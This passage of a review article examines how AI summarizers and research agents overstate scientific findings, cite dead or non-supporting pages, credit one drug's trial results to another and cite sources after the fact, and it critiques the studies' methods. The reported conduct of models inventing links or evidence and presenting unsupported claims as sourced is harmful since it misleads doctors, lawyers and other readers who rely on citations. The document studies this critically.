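Current systems therefore still overstate what their sources claim. The ranking differs from the one in 2025, when Claude did best and Peters and Chin-Yee recommended it for summarizing science. That advice may no longer hold, at least for long reports.

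Some of the overstated conclusions extended a result beyond the conditions of the experiment. Others combined separate findings into a claim that no source had tested, or used words such as "definitively" where the evidence was mixed. One report claimed that a method for training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problems caused by differences in their data while strictly preserving privacy. The cited research showed that the method reduces both those problems and the privacy risk, but eliminates neither. Questions about which of two approaches was more promising tended to produce more overstatement, apparently because they pushed the system to choose one.

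The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because a person who scored a sample of 73 conclusions agreed with only 62% of the judging program's ratings of 3 or more. Gemini also cited far more documents than the GPT systems, which gave the program more places to find contrary evidence. But within each system, reports with more citations didn't score noticeably worse, so the extra citations probably don't explain most of Gemini's result.

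A summary can also overstate how certain a finding is without changing its scope. For example, it might turn "tessavan may reduce attacks in adults under 65" into "tessavan reduces attacks in adults under 65". In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how certainty changed when models reworded single sentences from research papers and radiology reports. The attribution drift in newsroom tests is a related problem.

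When asked to rewrite a scientific finding as news, Claude Opus 4.7 made 32% of the sentences more certain and 24% less certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash made 50% more certain and 20% less certain. GPT-5.4 did the opposite, making 15% more certain and 31% less certain. When models reworked whole abstracts, fewer claims changed, between 15% and 25% depending on the model, but increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases.

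When Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly paraphrased radiology reports, the share of sentences whose certainty it had raised grew from 20% after one paraphrase to 40% after five. This is a concern for multi-agent research systems, though Belem and colleagues tested only a single model rewriting its own output.

Certainty is hard to measure because people disagree about it. Agreement among the human raters was only about 0.25, where 1 is perfect. The LLM judge that produced these figures matched the raters' average better than a typical individual rater did, but the researchers haven't checked its results for whole abstracts against human ratings.

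Whether a patient gets another scan or immediate treatment can depend on whether a record reads "possible pneumonia" or "pneumonia." Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, gave three models 1,200 clinical documents to summarize for another clinician or rewrite for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the expressions studied into definite statements. These figures are approximate because automatic rules identified the expressions, and reviewers found those rules were right 82% of the time.

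### Prompts and temperature

In Peters and Chin-Yee's test, instructing models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (an odds ratio of 1.90). DeepSeek had the largest increase on medical abstracts, from 46% to 87%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Telling the models to take a deep breath and work step by step made no significant difference overall.

The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They didn't test this explanation, and they tried only one wording of the instruction.

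More specific instructions have worked better in newer models. Belem and colleagues added three instructions one at a time: keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported, and keep the original level of certainty. Averaged across five models, the first two reduced the share of paraphrased findings with raised certainty only from 27% to 25%, and the third reduced it to 19%. With all three, the models lowered certainty about as often as they raised it, but they still changed it in about 40% of sentences. Du and colleagues also found that an instruction to preserve hedges helped but didn't solve the problem.

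Telling a model to respect the limits of the evidence can't do much if the model hasn't seen those limits. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 only 2%. Luna otherwise worked almost entirely from short search extracts. The researchers then had both models write their reports again, giving them the full text of the cited documents, instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or both. The table shows the share of conclusions that were materially overstated.

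| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Together, the documents and the instructions removed more than half of the overstated conclusions in both models' reports. The new reports were longer than the originals and contained only slightly fewer conclusions, so the improvement wasn't just a result of saying less. One original report recommended only flexible ways of protecting what an AI system has already learned, although the sources also supported rigid ones. The new version recommended protecting that knowledge and listed both kinds of method.

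Studies disagree on whether lowering temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, reduces overclaiming. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where a model almost always picks the likeliest next word, than at 0.7. They recommend 0 for important summaries. But Belem and colleagues found that temperature 0 increased changes in certainty by 9% to 20%, mostly by making claims more confident. The two studies used different models and tasks, and temperature may affect the scope of claims differently from their certainty. Measuring both in the same summaries would help settle the question. Many chat apps don't let users change the setting.

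### Why do models overstate?

Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that summaries broaden claims because training rewards confident answers, the same cause already proposed for attribution drift. They add that human raters may also prefer widely applicable answers. They note that ChatGPT-4.5, still a preview when they tested it, broadened claims less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence for their explanation, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were finished products and did at least as well.

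Belem and colleagues cite a more direct finding by Zhou and colleagues from 2024, that models favored confident wording after training on human feedback. That work concerned question answering, and the effect may not carry over to summaries. In summaries of safety-related claims, Tulu 3 hedged slightly more after preference training.

Models may also have learned to overstate from human writing. Most of the abstracts from general science journals already had broad conclusions, and journalists often drop hedges too. In Belem and colleagues' news task, Claude and Gemini used stock phrases from science reporting, such as "scientists have discovered", while the smallest GPT-5.4 model mostly kept the researchers' "we find" and changed certainty less often. But imitation probably isn't the whole explanation, because journalists' reports of the same findings changed the certainty in 24% of cases,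 compared with 44% to 75% for the models. This was not a controlled comparison, since the journalists may have had other information and aims.

Peters and colleagues raise a third possibility, that models use generics because they rate them as credible. ChatGPT-5's preference for generics fits this explanation. DeepSeek's choices fit it less well, because DeepSeek also rated generics as much more credible than laypeople did but almost never chose one.

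Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, had twelve models rate generic sentences and found that the ratings depended most on whether a model judged the sentence to be factually true. A model might therefore accept "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" because the trial's results broadly support it, even though the sentence omits the limits on that finding. This is conjecture, since the models in that study rated sentences instead of writing summaries.

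Belem and colleagues tested two other explanations. The first was length, since dropping a hedge makes a sentence shorter, but differences in length didn't fully account for the increase in certainty. They also asked the models how strongly they believed each finding, and found no meaningful link between those beliefs and the changes in certainty. Conflict with existing beliefs makes models misreport some claims, but this result suggests it doesn't explain why they sound too sure of others.

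The best-tested cause of overstatement is that research agents don't read most of what they cite. When Singha Roy and colleagues supplied the missing text, overstatement fell. But this can't explain the results for abstracts, because those models were given the entire abstract and still broadened its claims.

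## Do the cited sources support the claims?

An AI-written report can cite a real, on-topic page that doesn't support the claim. A reader needs to know four things before relying on a citation.

| Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Does the link work? | The link for the tessavan trial leads to an error page. |
| Is the page relevant? | The link opens a page about back pain. |
| Does the page support the claim? | The claim is that tessavan causes no serious side effects, but the page covers only the number of attacks. |
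| Did the page influence the claim? | The claim is that migraine is more common in women than in men. The page agrees, but the model wrote the sentence from memory. |

Software can test links. Judging relevance and support requires reading the page, and large studies usually use an LLM for this. Influence is the hardest to establish, because a sentence looks the same whether the model took it from the page or from its training data.

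### Links that lead nowhere

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested about 23,000 links that ten AI systems gave in answers to research questions. When a link failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

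Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed, and 3% to 13% had no archived copy. Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of both. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's deep research tool failed, but about two thirds of those had once led to real pages. For four of OpenAI's ordinary search models, none of the failed links had an archived copy. This is what we would expect if the models made up addresses instead of copying them from search results, though the researchers couldn't see inside the products to confirm it.

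Rao and colleagues also report that deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for ordinary search models. But they tested only two such agents, and Google's Gemini supplied almost three quarters of the agents' links, so the comparison mostly reflects one product. OpenAI's agent hallucinated only 3.5% of its links, below the average for ordinary search models.

Gaps in the archive should inflate the hallucination rates that Rao and colleagues report, since a real page that the archive never saved would count as hallucinated. They instead call their rates lower bounds because the archive is incomplete. Automated checks also fail some pages that work for people. When the researchers used a real browser to open 600 links that their software couldn't classify, 89% were live or were only blocking automated visitors.

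Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their own answers. The share of failed links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But a model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with a live one that doesn't support the claim, and the study didn't test for that.

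### Working links, unsupported claims

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested links, relevance and support together. They had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on questions from two public benchmarks. A program then paired each sentence with its citations and fetched the cited pages. An LLM judge decided whether each page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table gives the results for the 11 commercial models.

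| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Codex | 97% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 88% | 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
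| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 83% | 45% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The differences between these models appear only when a reader checks the cited pages for the specific fact. Someone who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would find almost nothing wrong with any model's citations. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links and the second most relevant pages, but the judge found that fewer than half of its citations supported the claims.

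Search engines may cause part of this gap between relevance and support. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, point out that searching by similarity of meaning finds pages on the same topic as a claim, whatever those pages conclude. Relevant results for "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" could include a trial that found a benefit, a trial that found none, or an announcement that a trial was about to begin.

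### How strict scoring lowers the figures

The judge gave a citation no credit if the page contradicted the claim, if the page didn't contain the relevant fact, or if the evidence was uncertain. The published scores combine all three cases, so a support score of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false, or even that the sources contradicted them.

The program's rule for pairing sentences with citations probably lowers the scores too. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it. Suppose a report contains this passage, with one citation to the tessavan news item at the end:

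> Migraine is a common condition. Several companies are developing new drugs for it. A 12-week trial of one of them, tessavan, enrolled 84 adults.

The news item supports only the last sentence, so the passage would score one out of three. Most readers would assume the citation covered only the trial and find nothing wrong with it.

Sentences with several citations have the reverse problem, because the judge compares the sentence with one page at a time. If a sentence cites one source for tessavan's age limit and another for its price, Liu and colleagues' rules credit both citations. Under Onweller and colleagues' rules, both would probably fail, because neither page contains both facts.

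The judge may also have seen only part of each page. For the relevance test, the researchers cut each page to its first 5,000 characters, less than two pages of print. They don't say whether they did the same for the support test. If they did, a result in the middle of a long article would have counted as missing.

The paper contains little evidence about the judge's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much these choices matter. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper gives it as 130, but some of the reported success rates, such as 83.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with that number, while all the reported rates are possible with 30.

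The ranking of models is probably more reliable than the percentages, since the same rules applied to every model. But a model that puts one citation at the end of each paragraph would score worse than an equally accurate model that cites every sentence.

### Does more searching make citations worse?

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, two models could make before writing. The table shows the share of citations that supported their claims.

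| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 30 | 43% | 69% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 70 | 36% | 62% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The links still worked and the pages were relevant at least 92% of the time at every level. The researchers conclude that the models found suitable pages but had more trouble getting the facts right as the number of pages grew, a problem they call information overload.

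That explanation is plausible, but the scoring rules could produce the same pattern. A model that has read more pages may write longer paragraphs with more introductory and connecting sentences, and the program would apply the closing citation to all of them. The model may also combine several sources in one sentence, and each source would then fail when judged alone. Someone could test this by scoring only the sentence directly attached to each citation, and by counting claims the source contradicts separately from claims it doesn't mention. If contradictions rose with the number of searches, the case for information overload would be much stronger.

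The samples also seem to have been small. The paper doesn't give the number of citations in this test, but Claude's unrounded scores at 70 calls match 29 supported citations out of 47, and GPT-5.4's at 150 calls match 20 out of 120, though multiples of these numbers would also fit. If the samples were that small, Claude's decline could be partly chance. GPT-5.4's decline is too large to be explained by chance, unless most of the citations came from one or two unusually bad reports.

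The fall in GPT-5.4's score is a good reason to run a larger test, but it isn't enough to show that users should limit how much a research agent reads. Claude scored higher at every level of searching than the 54% it scored in the main test, so the two tests may have used different questions. And when Singha Roy and colleagues compared reports by the same system, those with more citations didn't overstate their conclusions noticeably more often.

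### Why DeepResearch Bench gives higher scores

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one of the two benchmarks that supplied Onweller and colleagues' questions, has its own citation test, and the results look much better. AI systems wrote reports on 100 research tasks devised by experts. By the benchmark's measure, citation accuracy was 78% for OpenAI's deep research tool, 81% for Gemini's, 84% for Grok's and 90% for Perplexity's.

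The systems were different and older, so the scores don't show that citations have become worse. The method also differed, because an LLM judge extracts each report's statements and the links given for them, whereas Onweller and colleagues' program assigns citations by a fixed rule. The judge can therefore ignore an introductory sentence without its own citation. It also merges statements that repeat the same fact from the same page, then decides whether the page provides enough evidence for each remaining statement.

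The averaging also matters. According to the formula in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), which uses the same test, each report gets its own score, and the final figure is the average of those scores:

> citation accuracy = average over reports of (supported statements ÷ all distinct cited statements)

A short report therefore counts as much as a long one. Suppose a system writes one report in which all 5 citations support their claims and another in which only 20 of 100 do. Its citation accuracy is the average of 100% and 20%, or 60%, even though only 25 of its 105 citations (24%) support their claims. Onweller and colleagues seem to count all citations together, which gives long reports more weight. If long reports have worse citations, this difference in counting alone would produce a gap between the two studies' results.

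Systems scored by the same method can also differ widely, so scoring methods don't explain all of the differences. On DeepResearch Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search scored 94%, while two Perplexity models that reason before answering scored 39% and 49%. Another audit, DeepTRACE, found citation accuracy of 40% to 80% across systems, according to Rasheed and colleagues. Scoring the same reports with both methods would show how much of the gap comes from the scoring. Until then, a single percentage for "citation accuracy" means little unless readers know how it was scored.

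### The right evidence about the wrong subject

A citation can pass most automatic checks even though the evidence concerns something else. Suppose a doctor asks a clinical assistant about tessavan, and the search returns a large trial of an older migraine drug. The assistant writes:

> Tessavan is a new treatment for migraine. In a year-long trial of 900 adults, attacks fell by half.

The second sentence accurately reports the cited trial, and a checker that examined only that sentence would find it fully supported. But the doctor would read the sentence as reporting a result for tessavan.

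Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim (2026), in *Deceptive Grounding*, call this error deceptive grounding. They tested 13 models under conditions designed to provoke it, and in the hardest conditions the models made the error in 8% to 87% of cases. Models with extra training on medical or biomedical text had rates of up to 86.7%, and the researchers conclude that specialization made the problem worse.

The rate was much lower in ordinary use. Caruzzo and colleagues checked 740 drug-disease pairs in a clinical RAG system already in service and found the error in 7.8% of them. For recently approved drugs, the rate was 13.6%. Less research has been published on new drugs, so a search is probably more likely to return studies of similar, older drugs. If so, the error is most common for the drugs doctors have the least experience with, so they are less able to catch it.

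To find the cause, the researchers removed the drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models stopped attributing one drug's results to another, but they fabricated evidence instead. Filtering the search results would therefore not be enough. The model also has to indicate when it has no evidence about the drug in question.

Caruzzo and colleagues tested directly whether the cited evidence was about the drug the user asked about. The check caught 98.7% of the errors, and 97% of its flags were correct. They report that no existing evaluation framework includes such a check.

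Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar failure in ChemCrow, an AI agent for chemistry. It planned correct ways to make chemicals but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

### Did the source influence the claim?

A model can also write a claim from memory and then cite a page that agrees with it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call this post-rationalization. They define a citation as faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the model to write the statement. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory. If it then cites a retrieved page only because the page agrees, the citation is correct but not faithful.

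A citation is faithful if the model actually used the cited page to produce the claim. Wallat and colleagues argue that this matters in fields such as law and medicine, where sources can be so complex that most readers can't judge whether they support a claim and must depend on the model having used them properly. Faithfulness may matter less to readers who can check the claim against the page, but it should still matter when sources disagree. A model that starts from its own answer and looks for a page to match could pass over pages that contradict it, and a reader who followed the citation would not learn of them.

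To test for post-rationalization, Wallat and colleagues had Command R+, a model built for RAG, answer questions from five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a few words from each answer into a passage that didn't support it and asked the question again. The model cited the altered passage 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited before, and 12% of the time when it was a random one.

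The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful, which the experiment doesn't establish. The 57% is the share of doctored passages that the model cited. The experiment shows that matching words can lead a model to cite the wrong passage, but not how often this happens when nobody has planted those words.

A later test on a smaller model found a weaker effect. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) planted four words at a time and counted a citation only if the model attached it to the same claim as before. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B had correctly cited an article about Heath Ledger for the fact that he played the Joker. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, even though the Ledger article was still available.

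This happened for 9% to 15% of claims in three sets of questions based on Wikipedia and for 3% in a set based on other web pages. Three search agents trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers were no better. Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their test would have detected a change of about seven percentage points, so this kind of training might still have a smaller effect.

### Looking inside the model

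Planting words shows what can change a citation, but not what process inside the model leads it to cite. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied that process in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document containing the answer in the prompt and once with an irrelevant document that had the same sentence structure.

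They then used activation patching, which copies some of the numbers a model computes in one run into the other run to find out which of them affect the result. Just after the model had given its answer, they measured how strongly it preferred an opening square bracket, which would begin a citation, to a full stop. The effect of each patch is

> (preference after the patch − preference with the irrelevant document) ÷ (preference with the relevant document − preference with the irrelevant document)

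For example, if the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after a patch, the result is 3/6, so the patch restored half of the difference.

No single part of the model controlled citations. One important early step was detecting that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question. Replacing the numbers at the word "Uganda" in the question with those from the other run was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was the same in both runs. The numbers for the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected. Strengthening the parts involved in citing also restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers.

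van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, such as matching names, and can run separately from answering. Their evidence for name matching is strong, but it is less clear that the cue is shallow. If the irrelevant document gives the capital of some other country, matching the name is the right way to tell the two documents apart, and a careful reader would do it too. A harder test would use a document that is about Uganda but doesn't give its capital. If the model still cited it, that would show the model relying on the name alone.

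The study also doesn't establish whether the model cited the passages it used to answer. The researchers mapped the parts of the model that produce citations but not the parts that produce answers, so they couldn't compare the two. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document at a time. When they strengthened the same parts on questions that required several documents, the share of answers citing exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

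### Changing the source to see if the answer changes

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested more directly whether retrieved passages influence a model's answer. They changed a number in the passages, usually a date, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new number, and had answered from memory if it gave the old one.

Six open models answered from memory for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. Larger models generally did this more often than smaller ones in the same family, probably because they know more. The four largest models still gave a citation for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about the same share as for their answers from the passages.

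These rates depend on how believable the false number is. The 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 answered from memory 8.5% of the time when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years, and 17.6% of the time when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date where it would have accepted a plausible one, so the smaller changes are probably a better guide to ordinary behaviour.

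In an early version of the test, the researchers changed the passages but not their titles, so a model could read the original date in a title and seem to be answering from memory. Correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

In ordinary use, checking whether the source supports the claim can't reveal post-rationalization, because the source does support the claim. Abbas and colleagues present their experiment as confirmation, since an entailment model did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. But in the experiment, the altered passages contradicted those answers, and a good checker should have noticed the different dates. The result therefore shows a weakness in that checker, and the argument about ordinary use doesn't depend on it.

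The researchers had more success comparing how likely the model was to produce a number with and without the passages. But this comparison mostly detected whether the model already knew the number, not whether it relied on memory to answer. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, but it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases.

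Commercial models don't provide the probabilities that this comparison needs. Researchers could try the number-changing test on NotebookLM or ChatGPT, since it requires only a document they can edit. Abbas and colleagues used only open models with up to about 15 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the much larger models behind those products.

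## What do users believe about grounded tools?

How much harm an unsupported citation does depends partly on what readers expect of the tool. One common explanation for misplaced trust is that people think grounded tools cannot err. That explanation runs together several beliefs. Suppose an AI search tool says that tessavan causes no serious side effects and links to the news item, which contains nothing about side effects. A reader might accept the claim because of any of these beliefs:

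- The tool cannot err. This reader would have accepted the claim without a link.
- The tool errs, but cited answers are safe. This reader accepts the claim because of the link.
- The tool only repeats what its source says. This reader assumes that the news item reported no side effects, though the reader may still doubt the news item.

Researchers have watched some people treat cited answers as safe and asked them why. The evidence that people believe a tool only repeats its source is less direct, because researchers mostly infer this belief from what people say about other things. Few people in any of the studies thought the tools were infallible.

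### Twenty people using Copilot

For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues watched 20 people use Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in a sidebar of the Edge browser. Copilot searched the web and wrote answers with links. Participants thought aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and then planned a weekend visit to a city. The researchers also asked them why they thought Copilot had chosen particular facts and websites.

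Participants mostly pictured Copilot as a search engine that summarizes its results. "It's made its own search and then it's given me a concise list," one said, which is roughly how it works. They knew it could hallucinate, and some doubted it could tell a reputable website from a poor one. They commonly said they would check an answer that had real consequences.

Citations eased these worries. On factual questions, participants trusted the links wherever they led, and a link was usually enough to stop them from checking further, especially if the answer seemed plausible. One participant "would not go the extra step" of opening a cited page when the answer already gave the information needed. Participants were more suspicious of advertising, and wondered whether companies had paid for their links to appear, a habit they had learned from Google and social media. Whether a company paid for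 a link is a separate question from whether the page supports the sentence that cites it.

One participant asked Copilot about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and picked out a citation that looked trustworthy because it had a .org.uk address and seemed to come from an NHS trust. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe "Sage and Thyme", a mnemonic for structuring conversations with people in distress. The participant still thought the drawbacks Copilot listed, such as excessive bleeding or bruising, were correct because they sounded logical, but began to wonder whether they were true.

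This error was easy to spot, but the participant noticed it only after the interviewer's question. A page about the herb that didn't mention bleeding would have been much harder to catch, and that kind of mismatch is far more common in citation audits.

All 20 participants were students at one London university, 17 of them women, with an average age of 25. They used a version of Copilot that ran on GPT-4. Several listed Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, among the tools they had tried, so the sessions may be more than two years old. The tasks were also low-stakes, and someone choosing a restaurant has little reason to read the sources. Seymour and colleagues looked for themes instead of counting answers, so their study is good evidence that people reason this way, but not of how many do.

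### Few people think the tools cannot err

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people about ChatGPT in December 2024 and January 2025, nearly all of them in Germany and Switzerland. Most (82%) already knew about hallucinations. Only six (3%) expressed unrestricted trust, though one of those six put it at "90-95%". Another participant wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but lowered the figure to 70–80% for answers that had to be correct.

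The researchers recruited participants through a university, LinkedIn and email, so the sample may know more about AI than the public does. They also asked about ChatGPT in general, and someone could distrust what it writes from memory but still trust it completely with a document.

*Medical Students’ Perceptions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Large Language Models* (Athavale, Cresswell and Huffman, 2026) addresses the question more directly, but it reports the views of only nine students. A British medical school encouraged 284 second-year students to use NotebookLM for four months in 2025, with six guides to clinical examinations as its sources. Seven students answered a survey. Four of them rated NotebookLM as reliable and three were neutral, including two who had rarely or never used it. The other two students gave interviews, and one said that NotebookLM did "in a sense solve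 that problem of hallucinations".

That is the closest any of these users came to calling a grounded tool infallible, but the same student also recommended checking its answers against textbooks and lecture slides. The volunteers were probably more enthusiastic than their classmates, and two of the researchers taught them, which could have encouraged favourable answers. Since even this group said they checked the tool's answers, it is unlikely that many medical students believe NotebookLM is infallible.

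Clinicians who use AI scribes have often seen the errors themselves. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes a trial in which 47% of the staff surveyed reported hallucinations, including drug allergies and blood pressure readings that nobody had discussed. Some clinicians found this acceptable as long as they reviewed every note, and those in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* considered their scribe safe on the same condition. One intensive-care doctor interviewed for *Clinician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes in the Intensive Care Unit* expected more accurate records from a scribe "that's reviewed by a doctor". Clinicians also have an advantage over most users of grounded tools because they took part in the conversation that the tool summarizes.

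Public defenders have been sceptical too. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) cites interviews from 2025 in which 85% of them doubted that AI could reliably verify research output. The American Bar Association also tells lawyers to verify everything these tools produce, as *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) notes.

People who know that a tool can err may still not check its output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. The admission doesn't show why the author didn't check. They may have thought the tool was infallible, trusted its citations, or run out of time.

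### Why citations reassure people who expect errors

Other studies of students and the public fit what Seymour and colleagues saw, but less directly. For *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026) asked 63 final-year computer engineering students in autumn 2025 how they recognized hallucinations. Some treated missing sources as a warning sign, and some checked an answer by asking the AI where it came from. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 20% of participants suggested that ChatGPT should consistently cite its sources to remedy hallucination. Someone who thinks an answer without sources may be invented could easily conclude that an answer with sources is probably true, but neither study asked whether participants did.

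The engineering students also knew that citations could be wrong or invented. Nearly a quarter of their comments about kinds of hallucination concerned such sources. But experience with invented papers teaches people to check that a source exists. Current search tools usually cite real pages, so this check doesn't catch cases where the page fails to support the claim.

Users have a sensible reason to trust citations. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) explains that in legal research, an answer that links to sources a lawyer can open gives the lawyer a basis for verifying it. However, deciding whether a case supports a proposition can take substantial legal analysis. The link lets users check the answer, but they are wrong to assume that someone, or the tool itself, has already done so.

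### Does the tool only repeat its source?

None of these studies directly asked users whether a summary could contain something its source doesn't. The best hint that some people think it can't is in the survey by Ryser and colleagues, where some participants said they always verified ChatGPT's output but also admitted relying uncritically on its summaries. The researchers suggest that such inconsistencies may depend on time pressure or task complexity. Another possible explanation is that these participants didn't think a summary could need verifying.

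One participant, who apparently learned about hallucinations from the survey's own example, was alarmed "because I had a lot of texts summarized". This reaction is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who had never heard of hallucinations had no reason to worry about any kind of output.

Thinking of AI as a search engine could also lead people to this belief. Many of Shoufan and Esmaeil's students thought that AI looks up answers in a database and makes something up when it finds nothing. By that reasoning, a model given the right document wouldn't make anything up. Experiments with contradictory documents have shown otherwise, and one of the students had already seen a model's summary of a scientific paper include statistics that weren't in the paper.

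*Thinking Smarter, not Harder?* (Albrecht-Crane, 2025) describes a more serious error. Albrecht-Crane, a writing teacher, uploaded a chapter in which Bradley Dilger criticizes "extreme usability", the practice of removing almost all effort from using a product. NotebookLM reported that Dilger considered extreme usability crucial for coping with modern technology, and it repeated the error when asked to include the chapter's criticisms. A later attempt went much better. But a user who read only the early answers, and believed that NotebookLM just repeats its sources, would have thought Dilger supported extreme usability and seen no reason to open the chapter.

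This belief would also keep users from noticing omissions and overgeneralizations. A reader who thinks "tessavan reduces migraine attacks" is the news item's own conclusion won't look for the age limit.

### Where the beliefs come from

The comparison with search engines comes partly from the products. Copilot displayed messages such as "searching for vegetarian restaurants near Soho" while it worked. The comparison is accurate about where the information comes from, but it can mislead people about what the tool does with it. A conventional search result usually shows a title and an extract from the page, so the main risk is that the page is wrong. An AI answer rewrites the page, which adds the risk that the answer and the page disagree. Preferring .org addresses and watching for advertisements help only with the quality of the page.

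The comparison also affects how people check answers. Seymour's participants often planned to verify Copilot's answers with a search engine, which could lead them back to the pages Copilot had used. Reading those pages carefully would expose a misreported source, but it wouldn't provide independent evidence that the source was right.

Seymour and colleagues trace trust in citations to academic writing, where readers expect a footnote to be accurate and to support the sentence it follows. Their participants had probably seldom seen citations made in bad faith. This explanation is plausible for students, but the researchers didn't compare them with people who rarely read academic work. If the explanation is right, citations should reassure those people less.

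Vendors' descriptions could encourage users to believe that a tool only repeats its sources. Google renamed NotebookLM to Gemini Notebook in July 2026, when it had more than 30 million users. *NotebookLM is now Gemini Notebook* (Woodward, 2026) promises data analysis "grounded in your sources", and Google's *Take your notebooks further by adding NotebookLM as a source* (2026) describes responses "grounded in the sources in your notebook". Both phrases describe what the model works from, and a careful reader could accept them without expecting every sentence to be faithful.

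Other descriptions go further. In an April announcement for schools, Google (2026) described answers "based strictly on their class content, ensuring help is relevant and reliable". Steven Johnson, a writer who helped Google design NotebookLM, said in 2024 that it could answer questions "based entirely on the source materials you've uploaded". Albrecht-Crane calls Johnson's claim inaccurate because what a model learned in training also shapes its summaries. The TikTok test supports this objection, since NotebookLM added interpretations that had no basis in the documents. Institutions also repeat the vendors' wording. The IT department at Washington University in St. Louis tells staff and students that the tool is "grounded in the sources you provide".

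Vendors also publish warnings. OpenAI concedes that ChatGPT Enterprise can struggle to summarize very large documents, and Woodward's announcement has an AI-generated audio version with the notice "Generative AI is experimental". Seymour and colleagues observe that companies often market LLMs as time-savers while telling users to verify the output. But few people believe that AI never makes mistakes, so a general warning that it does tells them little. Someone who expects errors in general but thinks a citation rules them out could agree with the warning and still trust cited answers. It would be more useful to warn users that the linked page may not support the sentence that cites it.

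It isn't clear how much users notice any of this wording. None of Seymour's participants mentioned learning to write prompts from the vendor's material. They relied on trial and error, friends and social media. Messages inside the product may therefore have more influence than announcements or help pages, though none of these studies tested the effect of either.

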